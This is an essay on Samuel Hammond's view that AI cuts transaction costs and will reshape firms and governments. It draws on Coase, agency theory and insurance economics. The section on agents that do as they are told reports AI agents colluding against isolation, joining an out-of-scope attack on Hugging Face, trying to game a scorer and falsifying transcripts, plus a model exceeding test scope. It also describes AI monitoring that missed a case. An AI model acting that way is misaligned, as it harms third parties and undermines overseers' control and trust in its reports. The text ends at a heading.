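# Samuel Hammond on AI, falling transaction costs and institutional change

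## Hammond's essays and the economics behind them

Samuel Hammond is an economist who works on AI policy in Washington. His main claim is that transaction costs shape institutions. A transaction cost is the cost of arranging and policing an exchange, rather than of producing the thing exchanged. AI is changing these costs, and Hammond argues that firms and governments built around the old costs will have to change too.

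Samuel Hammond is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works between Silicon Valley and Washington, according to its staff profile, *Samuel Hammond* (2026). Most of the argument first appeared in his newsletter, Second Best. In *White House Policy on AI* (2023), his written testimony to a House subcommittee, he described his subject as the "second order effects" of technology on institutions. He called ignoring these effects the Horseless Carriage Fallacy, after the mistake of thinking that the car replaces the horse and everything else stays the same.

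Hammond came to the subject from libertarianism, but he now holds that liberty depends on a capable state. In Part II of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he writes that he was an anarchist through his teens and gave it up because he decided that anarchy would not last. If a country broke up into many small jurisdictions that people could join and leave at will, agreements between them would be costly to make and enforce, so the strong could conquer the weak. To survive, the others would merge, harmonise their laws and pay for common defence, which would soon recreate centralised states. In the Center for Humane Technology's 2025 interview *The Narrow Path*, he added that property rights, religious freedom and the rule of law are recent constructions, and that some of them came from states growing stronger.

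Hammond qualified that change of mind, writing that anarchy would collapse back into central government "absent dramatic technological change". AI may well be such a change, and later in the same essay he allows that it could make a high-tech anarchy viable.

### The essays

The title of the series refers to Thomas Hobbes, who gave the name Leviathan to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Part I of *AI and Leviathan*, dated 23 August 2023, opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could drop their privacy norms, shield their houses, or have the state hunt down the glasses. They could not all agree to leave the glasses alone, since each person gains by keeping a pair whatever the others do. Hammond then turns to the printing press and the English Civil War. Parliament's controls on the press all but collapsed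 in 1643, and religious radicals could then find one another and organise much more easily. He grants that the war had many causes, so the comparison illustrates his thesis more than it supports it. The essay ends with liberal democracy on "a knife edge" between a surveillance state and political fragmentation.

Part II of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) followed on 28 August and contains most of the economics. In Part III, dated 11 September, Hammond sets out a scenario from 2024 into the 2040s that assumes the US government adapts little or not at all. He calls the scenario informed speculation.

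Part III also mentions a better outcome, "a constrained AI Leviathan", and leaves it for a Part IV that seems never to have appeared. The notes to *AI and State Capacity*, a TechFreedom podcast episode about the series, link to only three parts, and no fourth has surfaced elsewhere. The nearest substitute is an answer Hammond gave in the Future of Life Institute's October 2023 interview, *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*. The Cognitive Revolution later rebroadcast the interview as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, with a transcript. Asked what a constrained Leviathan was, Hammond said "limited government", then argued that agencies must adopt AI quickly just to keep pace with the private parties they deal with.

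Later works extend the series. "Ninety-five theses on AI" (2024) condenses Hammond's views into numbered propositions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to each in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, agreeing that technological transitions cause regime changes. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) presents the argument in academic form, using the idea of a "narrow corridor" between state and society in which liberty survives. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.) The Center for Humane Technology interview focuses on how fragile existing institutions are. In February 2026, on *ForeCast*, the podcast of the research group Forethought, Hammond discussed whether falling transaction costs would push states towards privatisation.

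### Why firms exist

Hammond takes his central idea from "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), by the British economist Ronald Coase. Economists at the time described an economy coordinated by prices, with nobody in charge. But prices do very little inside a firm, where a worker moves from one department to another because a manager says so. Coase asked why so much work is done under managers if markets coordinate so well.

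His answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. If the arrangement lasts months or years, the buyer also has to guess at the start what will be useful later. An employment contract avoids much of this, because the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits and the employer fills in the details as they come up. But managing also has costs, and they rise as a firm grows, because managers with more to direct make worse use of their resources. In this original theory of the firm, a firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as it would on the market or in another firm.

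In a footnote, Coase considered how the telephone would affect the size of firms. They would shrink if it lowered the cost of using the market more than the cost of managing, and grow if it lowered the cost of managing more. Likewise, Hammond's claim that AI lowers transaction costs is not enough to predict whether firms or states will grow or shrink, because that depends on which costs fall faster.

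### Three groups of cost

In Part III, Hammond sorts transaction costs into three groups: search and information, bargaining and coordination, and monitoring and enforcement. The economist Carl Dahlman drew a similar classification from Coase's work in 1979. A homeowner with a leaking roof faces all three. The homeowner has to find roofers and learn which are competent (search and information), settle the price and scope of the work (bargaining), and get the neighbour's agreement if the roof covers two houses (coordination). Someone then has to check that the roofer laid the felt that the contract specified (monitoring), and go to court if not (enforcement).

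Monitoring is hard here because the homeowner cannot see under the tiles. The homeowner wants a sound roof, but the roofer wants to finish by Friday. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, a common difficulty in getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when you cannot fully observe them. The resulting losses are agency costs. In a 1976 paper on corporate ownership, Michael Jensen and William Meckling included in these costs what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on proving good faith, and any remaining loss. An owner who stops checking spends less on monitoring but may lose far more through bad work, so low spending on monitoring does not mean that agency costs are low.

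Voters and ministers have the same relationship, as do ministers and civil servants, which is one reason Hammond thinks he can apply the analysis of firms to states.

### Bargaining over harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision causing it. The usual example is factory smoke that damages the neighbours' health, and economists who followed Arthur Pigou thought the remedy was to tax the factory. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Coase answered that protecting the neighbours also harms the factory, so the question is which harm is cheaper to avoid. He argued that if bargaining were free, the parties would arrive at the cheaper solution by themselves, whoever held the legal right at first.

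Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of harm to its neighbours, the factory could prevent it for $60, and the law allows the smoke. The neighbours could pay the factory $80 to stop, which would leave each side $20 better off. If arranging the deal costs $5, there is still a gain of $35 to share, so they make the deal. If arranging it costs $50, that is more than the $40 gain, so they don't make the deal and the smoke continues.

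If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 100 for permission to pollute, so it spends the 60 on prevention and nobody needs to bargain. The smoke therefore stops under either rule when bargaining is cheap, but the result depends on the law when bargaining is expensive. Coase spent much of the paper on the case where bargaining is expensive, though people often remember him for the frictionless one.

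With a thousand households downwind, 50 is the more realistic figure. Each household loses only a tenth of a unit to the smoke, and each would breathe the cleaner air whether or not it had contributed. Clean air is a public good, like national defence, because people can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. Every household therefore has a reason to let the rest pay, and someone has to spend time and money getting households to contribute.

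A regulator could also stop the smoke. If an agency could do this at an administrative cost of 20, society would come out 20 ahead, whereas a private bargain costing 50 would never happen. If the cost of bargaining fell to 5, the private deal would produce a gain of 35 and become the better option. This is a small example of Hammond's argument about government. The argument may not hold if the same technology also makes the agency more efficient. If the agency's cost fell from 20 to 2, its gain would be 38, and regulation would again be the better option.

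Hammond's summary departs from Coase on one point, the taxing of polluters. He writes in Part II that where negotiation is impractical, it is easier to tax polluters according to the estimated damage. Coase accepted that regulation could do better than bargaining when smoke affects many people, but he was sceptical of the tax. He saw government as a kind of super-firm with its own running costs, and thought it was sometimes cheapest to put up with the harm.

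### Why contracts fail

Coase did not fully explain why some contracts cost so much more than others. The American economist Oliver Williamson worked on this question for decades, most fully in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He started from the premise that nobody can anticipate every circumstance, so contracts have gaps. Some people will exploit a gap when they can gain from it, by deceit if necessary, which Williamson called opportunism. These problems are manageable while the injured party can take its business elsewhere. They become serious when one side has made an investment that is worth much less with any other partner.

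Suppose a supplier spends 100 on a press that stamps doors for one carmaker, and the press would be worth only 20 in any other use. The supplier could choose among customers before buying the press. Once it has bought the press, the carmaker can find a pretext to reopen the price, and the supplier will accept a lower one rather than walk away, as long as the press still earns more than 20. A supplier who foresees this will not buy the press. The carmaker may end up buying the press or the supplier, which moves the work inside a single firm.

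This affects how far Hammond's argument reaches. Better monitoring will catch a supplier who uses thin steel, but it won't raise the resale value of the press. A carmaker who openly demands a lower price also isn't hiding anything for monitoring to detect.

### From costs to institutions

A change in costs reorganises institutions only if there is some pressure on those that no longer fit, which Hammond discusses in Part II. He argues that managers need not have heard of Coase, because firms that outsource the wrong things make less money and then either close or reorganise. He concedes that governments face weaker and less direct pressure, which comes from bondholders, from capital and workers that can move away, and at the extreme from revolt. He cites the American Revolution and the break-up of the Soviet Union as examples of what can happen to states that expand past their best size.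 Those events are rare, and a government can go on for a long time in a form that no longer suits its costs. Hammond's scenario in Part III depends on that delay, since it describes a government that fails to adapt while everyone else does.

Such a government would be losing what economists call state capacity, its ability to carry out what it decides, for example to tax, adjudicate and enforce. Hammond has some direct historical evidence here, from a study of the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times, and they used those differences to estimate what happened when politicians could monitor distant officials more closely. They found that easier monitoring was an important driver of the bureaucracy's growth. Where monitoring was difficult, the state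 tended to stay small and to run on personal trust.

The study is good support for the claim that monitoring costs shape governments. It fits less well with the expectation that cheaper monitoring will shrink them, because in this case the state grew. Hammond leaves the question open in Part II. He writes that with AI, regulators might make far more detailed rules, or compliance might become so automatic that regulators need far fewer people and buildings.

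## How AI would change monitoring, bargaining and the firm

The railway and the telegraph lowered the cost of watching distant officials. Hammond expects AI to lower many costs at once, each through a separate mechanism.

### Information

In Part I, Hammond argues that neural networks can now read data that people have always given off but nobody could use. A person's walk identifies them even if they cover their face. Software can work out which keys someone pressed from the sound of their typing. A model can reconstruct people's poses through a wall from the way their bodies disturb the Wi-Fi signal in a room.

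In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, he explained this by how models learn. Training reduces a model's cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the data. If a model predicting keys from their sound gives the correct key a probability of 1 in 2, its error on that key is one bit, and at 1 in 32 the error is five bits. To reduce its average error, the model has to find whatever in the sound distinguishes one key from another, and nobody needs to know in advance what that is. The method also works on old recordings, so a video call that seemed harmless at the time could reveal a password years later.

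This lets a buyer, an insurer or an employer learn about the other party without asking, but only if there is a signal to detect. Every keystroke makes a sound, but it is much less clear that every lie shows on the face. Hammond nevertheless writes in Part I that AI turns a snapshot of a face into a polygraph that is more than 93% accurate, and in the interview he put the figure for video at over 95%.

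Both figures could be accurate for the recordings they came from but not for other settings. A model that learns from courtroom clips may rely on the room, the camera angle or the kind of person who tends to be on trial, none of which would help in a job interview. Volunteers who lie in a laboratory have little to lose, so they may not behave like someone hiding a theft. A useful test would involve new people in a new setting, and Hammond reports none for either figure.

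Even a lie detector that really was 93% accurate could make mostly false accusations. If 20 of 1,000 employees were lying about something, and the system was right 93% of the time about liars and honest people alike, it would catch about 19 liars but also accuse about 69 honest employees. Only around one accusation in five would be correct. The 99.999% reliable detector Hammond imagines in Part II would solve this problem, but the error rate would have to fall by a factor of 7,000 to reach that level.

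### Monitoring

Software has checked what people say and write for years, but crudely, by looking for banned words. People get around these filters by using other words. Hammond notes that YouTube speakers say "unalived" instead of "murdered" to get past the algorithm. A language model can process the meaning of a sentence, so the euphemism no longer helps. In 2023, he gave the example of the games company Activision, which had announced that it would use language models to moderate voice chat in Call of Duty.

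Hammond's other example was office software. Microsoft was putting GPT-4 into Word, Excel, Teams and Outlook, and he expected that a manager would soon be able to ask the software who had been most productive that week. Before, an employer who wanted to know this had to decide what to count, work out how to count it, and pay someone to read the results.

I would not put equal weight on the two examples.

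A model that understands language can detect abuse mostly from the words themselves, but much productive work is never written down. An employee who spends a day talking a colleague out of a bad plan leaves less of a record in Teams than one who sends long messages all day. Once staff learn what the software measures, they have a reason to produce more of it.

### Search and bargaining

Hammond's usual example of easier bargaining is Uber, whose passengers never haggle with the driver. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could also spare people from haggling over purchases where no platform sets the price. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to research products and compare prices on people's behalf, which would remove much of the effort of buying. Hadfield and Koh also give reasons people might get worse deals.

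In a model by Liang, everyone sends an AI copy of themselves to look for a partner. The copies can search an unlimited population with almost no effort, but they represent their owners slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on many traits, these small errors add up, and people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the copies.

In bargaining, the problem is that people can often get better terms by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are, and the owner of an AI agent can choose how hard it bargains. Suppose a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay $100, so a deal would create a gain of $40. If each tells their agent to hold out for at least $25 of that gain, the seller's agent will accept no less than $85, the buyer's agent will offer no more than $75, and there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to design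 such agents could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

### Agents that do as they are told

Hammond's boldest claim, made in the interview, is that the principal-agent problem disappears if your agent "does exactly as you ask and works 24/7". In Part III, he writes that AIs don't shirk and that even one human in the process can become the bottleneck.

An agent that works hard may still not do what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh accept that developers may be able to design agents that don't shirk. But developers can't write a reward that covers every circumstance, just as lawyers can't write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. An agent with a mistaken aim does more harm if it works hard.

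An incident in July 2026 tested the premise. OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to trick it into passing them. The agents did not shirk, since they kept at it for days and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

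Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a second case. In 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Both cases show that capable agents sometimes knowingly exceed their instructions, which Hammond's premise rules out. But the agents in both cases had the job of breaking into computers, and the British test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often an agent that processes invoices would exceed its instructions.

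METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

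Most agency costs are small daily losses rather than catastrophes. Still, the reviewers' reasoning is awkward for Hammond. METR was reassured by the limited capability of today's agents, but the companies he predicts would need much more capable ones.

### Using AI to check AI

AI could do the checking too. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents that act at superhuman speed. Anthropic already does some of this, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on its automated monitoring of how staff use its models.

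According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-driven search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No human staff could have read that much, so AI has clearly made a new kind of monitoring possible, although the first search missed a serious incident.

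Closer reading costs more. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so a monitor can't assume the records are accurate. Routine checks would cost less than investigating a major incident, but they would still cost money and miss things, so AI reduces agency costs without ending them. The saving is probably largest where results are easy to check and smallest where checking takes almost as much work as doing the job.

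### The three-person company

In Part III, Hammond predicts that by 2032–2035 as few as three people will be able to create a company worth billions of dollars by designing workflows for teams of AIs. These companies would deal with one another through smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. Their dealings would be so fast that it would become hard to say where one firm ends and the next begins.

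As with the telephone, whether firms would shrink in Coase's sense depends on whether contracting or supervision gets cheaper faster. If the work itself costs the same inside or outside, a company that needs bookkeeping and advertising compares the cost of contracting out each task with the cost of supervising it in-house.

| Change | Bookkeeping: contract / supervise | Advertising: contract / supervise | Done in-house |
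| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 40 / 30 | 40 / 60 | Bookkeeping |
| Contracting costs halve | 20 / 30 | 20 / 60 | Neither |
| Supervision costs halve | 40 / 15 | 40 / 30 | Both |
| Both costs halve | 20 / 15 | 20 / 30 | Bookkeeping |
| Contracting falls by three quarters, supervision by half | 10 / 15 | 10 / 30 | Neither |
| Contracting falls by half, supervision by three quarters | 20 / 7.5 | 20 / 15 | Both |

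When both costs halve, the company saves money but its boundary stays where it was.

The number of employees is a poor guide to a company's size by Coase's measure. A company of three people could run both tasks through its own AI agents, which would make it large by that measure, or it could buy everything from suppliers. Hammond's prediction about headcount could therefore come true through cheaper supervision alone, while his prediction about blurred boundaries requires cheaper contracting. An economist would have to look at how much of a company's work comes from outside to tell which was happening.

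### What economists expect

Hadfield and Koh see forces that favour larger firms. They argue that many limits on a firm's growth are human, since people can pass on only so much of what they know and most would rather not be working. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. An agent's training in one industry may also be useful in another. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across industries as it gets cheaper to hold different capabilities in one firm and as markets come to value similar capabilities. Hadfield and Koh offer this as a possibility for economists to study, and add that large firms need not have market power or harm consumers.

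Several papers from 2026 start instead from cheaper contracting. *The Headless Firm* argues that the efficient firm may shrink if agents make it easier to find prices, negotiate and enforce agreements. The effect would be uneven, because a company whose essential records sit in one system can find it very costly to switch, and Williamson's hold-up problem then still favours keeping the work in-house. *Going Headless?* applies the argument to companies that sell AI products for a single field, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole package because connecting separate components cost more than the seller's mark-up. Now that an agent can do much of the connecting, they will pay less for the parts it can assemble and keep paying for the rest.

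Some costs may not fall when contracting costs do. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that someone has to be accountable for work once it is in use. A company that uses agents from five suppliers to prepare its tax return still has to answer to the tax office, and it may prefer to keep the work where it can defend it. Research on business software also supports some caution. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), earlier studies broadly support the prediction that companies build software specific to them and buy generic software.

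Supervision will also still have costs. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the cost of each exchange when agents work in teams as a weighted sum of six items: computing and delay, handoffs, information lost in summaries, drift in meaning, checking, and governance. The cost of a job is the total over all its exchanges, so an extra agent is worth having only if it adds more than it costs to keep informed and to check. If every agent deals with every other, five agents form 10 pairs and ten agents form 45. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a similar warning from a 2025 article in the *California Management Review* that agents would change the boundaries of firms but not Coase's reason for having them.

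These arguments are mostly theoretical and lead to different conclusions. Hammond's three-person company is compatible with nearly all of them, so it is a weak test of his claim about transaction costs.

### Separation anxiety

Better monitoring also affects which people share a firm or an insurance pool. Hammond calls this argument "separation anxiety" and made it well before the Leviathan essays. In *The "Why" in Wage Segregation*, Hammond (2016) begins with insurance and then extends the argument to wages.

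Take a town with equal numbers of careful and reckless drivers. Each year a careful driver has a one in ten chance of a crash that costs $10,000, and a reckless driver has a three in ten chance. The expected cost is $1,000 for a careful driver and $3,000 for a reckless one. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $2,000 to break even, leaving aside its overheads. Then a rival gets hold of driving data, picks out the careful drivers and offers them cover for $1,200. They leave, and the first insurer has to raise its price to $3,000. Careful drivers save $800 each and reckless drivers pay $1,000 more, although the number of crashes is the same. (If the data also led people to drive better, that would be a real gain.)

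A pool can also break up without any new data. Careful drivers who would pay no more than $1,500 will refuse a $2,000 policy and go without. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can also get customers to sort themselves by risk, for instance by selling a cheap policy with limited cover that appeals only to careful drivers. Reckless drivers then already pay their full $3,000, so better monitoring would cost them nothing extra, and it would let careful drivers buy full cover. The harm Hammond describes therefore occurs only if the pool has survived until monitoring arrives, perhaps because the law required it or because nobody had the data to break it up.

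Insurance pools may be more stable than the 1976 model implies. In *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018) let insurers and customers choose what to disclose, and found that some pooling remains when there are two types of customer. But their model assumes that customers know things about their own risk that insurers don't, so it gives little reason to expect pooling to survive if software can measure that risk directly.

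Hammond thinks that large American employers in the mid-twentieth century ran a similar pool. They couldn't see exactly who contributed what, and unions negotiated for everyone together, so pay was fairly flat. Suppose one worker produces $140 of value an hour, another produces $60, and both earn $100. Once someone can measure the difference, a rival can offer the first worker $130, and the employer can no longer afford to pay the other worker $100. Hammond's example is the journalist Ezra Klein, who left the *Washington Post* to start Vox after online readership figures made it easier to see which writers drew an audience.

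Hammond cited two studies. Song and colleagues found that growing differences between firms accounted for over two-thirds of the rise in US earnings inequality from 1981 to 2013. In Sweden, Hakanson and colleagues found that skill differences grew between firms and shrank within them from 1986 to 2008, mainly because the information technology sector expanded. Both findings show workers sorting into different firms, but they don't establish that monitoring was the cause, since technology companies hiring a lot of highly skilled people would produce the same pattern. Hammond presented his explanation as a theory and wrote that no one really knew why the sorting was happening.

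AI would strengthen the mechanism if it could find signs of risk or productivity in data that people never meant to hand over. In the interview, Hammond imagined five-star Uber passengers riding only with five-star drivers, and people with perfect credit scores and driving records moving to the same communities. His 2016 essay concludes that redistribution would have to constantly counteract this sorting, because competition would keep separating the groups. He suggested thinking of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a pool that the government enforces because the market can't sustain it.

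## Why government functions would move to private organisations

Hammond reasons about governments much as he does about firms. His argument has five premises, which he presents across Parts II and III of *AI and Leviathan*.

1. Governments, like firms, take on work that would cost too much to arrange by contract. A new road affects so many people that they could hardly negotiate it among themselves, and the same goes for pollution. Governments also set shared standards, such as time zones and units of measurement, much as a company makes all its staff use the same software.
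2. AI lowers the cost of arranging these things by contract.
3. Constitutional rights stop a liberal government from monitoring people as closely as a private organisation can.
4. Private organisations adopt AI faster than governments do.
5. AI lets people send agencies and courts more than they can process. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until real visitors can't get through.

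Hammond concludes that slow governments will either break up or shrink to a few core tasks. Private organisations would then supply security, rules and other public goods to the people they admit, an arrangement he calls techno-feudalism.

### Airports and taxis

Hammond describes airports as "mini, opt-in surveillance states". Passengers put up with face scanners and pat-downs because they have chosen to fly. He thinks private organisations are well suited to this kind of policing, since they don't owe people the same rights as a government does and can turn away anyone who rejects the rules. He also thinks competition and explicit contracts make these organisations easier to trust.

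Demand for security moved airport screening in the United States the other way, from private companies to the government. Airlines used to hire private companies to screen passengers, but Congress gave the job to a new federal agency after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That agency still does the screening at most US airports, and the contractors at the others follow its procedures.

Ride-hailing is a better example. Uber and Lyft connected riders directly with drivers, and their ratings served some of the purposes of city taxi licensing. Hammond writes that taxis went from about 90% of New York trips to about 10% in five years, which moved the market's governance from a public commission to competing platforms.

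The city's trip records show a large but slower fall. In January 2015, yellow and green taxis made about 14 million trips and Uber made about 2 million, so taxis made close to 90% of them. In February 2020, taxis made fewer than 7 million trips and the app companies made almost 22 million, so the taxis' share was just under a quarter. It fell to about a tenth in January 2021, but by then the pandemic had emptied the city's offices.

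The public commission still licenses Uber drivers and the cars they use. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for such cars and approved a minimum rate of pay for app drivers.

Hammond expected driverless taxis to be the next step. They now operate, but under terms that a public regulator can change. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo said nobody was hurt and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

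### Bargaining in place of regulation

Seb Krier gives the most hopeful account of cheaper contracting in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute that draws on research from 2025. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He is also one of Hammond's co-authors on the 2025 paper.

Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that negotiates for them based on what they care about. If your child has asthma, your agent quotes a fee for any diesel truck to use your street, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, the agents clear the road for her. Ten thousand residents could also agree almost instantly on a joint price for a factory's extra emissions, so the cost of organising them would no longer prevent a deal.

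A developer who needs every homeowner on a street to agree is a harder case, because any owner can hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that the owners form a club. Each would privately state the least they would accept, and software would turn the answers into a single offer at a common price. He argues that owners would have no reason to exaggerate, since a higher figure wouldn't raise what they were paid and might prevent the sale.

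The owner who wants the most can gain by overstating their price. Suppose every owner must be paid the same amount, and nine would accept $5,000 while the tenth wants $12,000. The lowest price that all ten will accept is $12,000, for a total of $120,000. If the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total, the tenth owner can claim to need $15,000 and collect an extra $3,000. A claim of $16,000 would end the project, but the owner doesn't know the developer's limit and may well take the risk.

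Faster agents don't solve this problem, because it comes from what people choose to reveal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Krier suggests two further remedies for holdouts. Owners could pay a regular tax on whatever price they claim, which would make exaggerating expensive, and residents who block a project could have to compensate the people who lose out as a result. Both require someone with the power to collect money from people who never agreed to pay.

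Krier accepts that the state would keep this kind of role. If a trucking company agrees to a fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to enforce the deal. Someone also has to decide at the start whether residents have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to pass, which affects who ends up richer. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. Krier's state would be leaner than today's, but it would still provide courts and security, which Hammond expects to become largely private.

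### How railways enlarged the government

Hammond's own historical evidence, a study of the nineteenth-century federal bureaucracy, points towards a larger state. In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) built a database of 304,441 employees from official staff lists, leaving out the Post Office, the army and the courts. They then estimated travel times between Washington and each county in every decade. Hammond cited their working paper, which also used the telegraph, but the final version uses only travel times.

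Railway companies built lines to places that were already growing, and growing places attract officials anyway. The economists therefore compared counties with similar amounts of new track and similar gains in access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. Adams and Medina counties in Ohio, for example, got no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved equally. But in the 1840s, new lines elsewhere cut travel time to Washington by 20% from Medina and only 4% from Adams.

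A typical reduction in travel time to Washington (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) raised the chance that a county had any federal official by 10 percentage points, or about a third of the average. If journeys had stayed as slow as in 1820, about 404 fewer counties (24%) would have had a federal presence in 1900–1905. Faster journeys to New York, Chicago and other commercial centres had no such effect, so the connection to the capital itself seems to have mattered. This may be partly because Washington could help distant officials solve problems, as well as check on them. But the effect came mainly from the tax bureaus, where corruption was a particular danger, which suggests that monitoring was important.

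These results are a problem for Hammond's argument in two ways. First, the railways made both private trade and government supervision cheaper, and the federal government still expanded. Counties whose access to markets improved were also more likely to gain federal officials, although the study included market access only as a control and wasn't designed to test its effect. Second, the officials were often collecting taxes. The cost of private contracts isn't the reason governments collect taxes, so cheaper contracts wouldn't remove the need for tax collection.

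Hammond's conclusion therefore depends on something preventing governments from using AI as they used the railways. His candidates are constitutional rights and slow adoption.

### Buying what the state may not collect

Hammond uses a near-perfect lie detector to illustrate how the constitution limits government. The US government could not make a suspect take the test, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Most private organisations are not bound by the amendment. A federal law forbids employers to require polygraph tests, but Hammond thinks it would be unenforceable once software could judge honesty from a secret recording, so private organisations would end up doing the closest monitoring.

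But the government can also obtain data that companies have already collected. One way is to demand it, but the U.S. Supreme Court made that harder in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to get Google's records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union, and Google eventually gave them three names. The Court held that taking a person's location data from a company is a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if the data covers only a couple of hours, so police will normally need a valid warrant.

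The other way to get information is to buy it. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information and that this had produced valuable intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* (2026). A spokesperson later said that Patel had not said the FBI was buying Americans' location data.

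Nobody outside government knows the full scale of its personal data purchases. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in a presentation published by California's privacy agency, put federal spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and possibly billions, but the contracts they identified totalled about $86 million. The law is also unsettled. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the government can still buy personal data after the Supreme Court's ruling.

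Private monitoring adds to what the state can see as long as agencies can buy the data, but they can only buy what companies keep. Police used to search Google's location database thousands of times a year. Google has since moved those histories onto users' phones, so police with a similar warrant would now find nothing there, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. This supports a weaker version of Hammond's premise, in which the state can still see a great deal, but what it sees depends on companies' decisions.

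### How far behind is government?

Hammond gives reasons to expect a gap in adoption in the United States, though he doesn't measure it. The reasons include judicial review, procurement rules, the Senate filibuster and resistance from public sector unions. He expects countries with ministerial systems and high public trust to reform faster.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse public comments on its proposals, and other agencies are using or testing similar tools. Former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made this way, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A company that uses the same software to sort customer complaints faces much less legal risk from the courts.

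A government that is slow to build AI can still benefit from it by buying it. Private companies built and ran most American railways, and federal officials bought tickets. Hammond expects governments to buy AI in the same way, and he treats this as a sign of decline. In his scenario, by the late 2030s the US government hands its major projects to companies such as Amazon, Palantir and SpaceX and becomes "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts".

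This argument doesn't distinguish between two kinds of private provision. A government that hires SpaceX to launch a satellite still chooses the satellite, pays for it and can hire someone else next time. A neighbourhood that gives up on the police and buys its own drones takes over both the decision and the work from government. Only the neighbourhood's case is techno-feudalism, but slow adoption could lead to either.

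### More lawsuits and more comments

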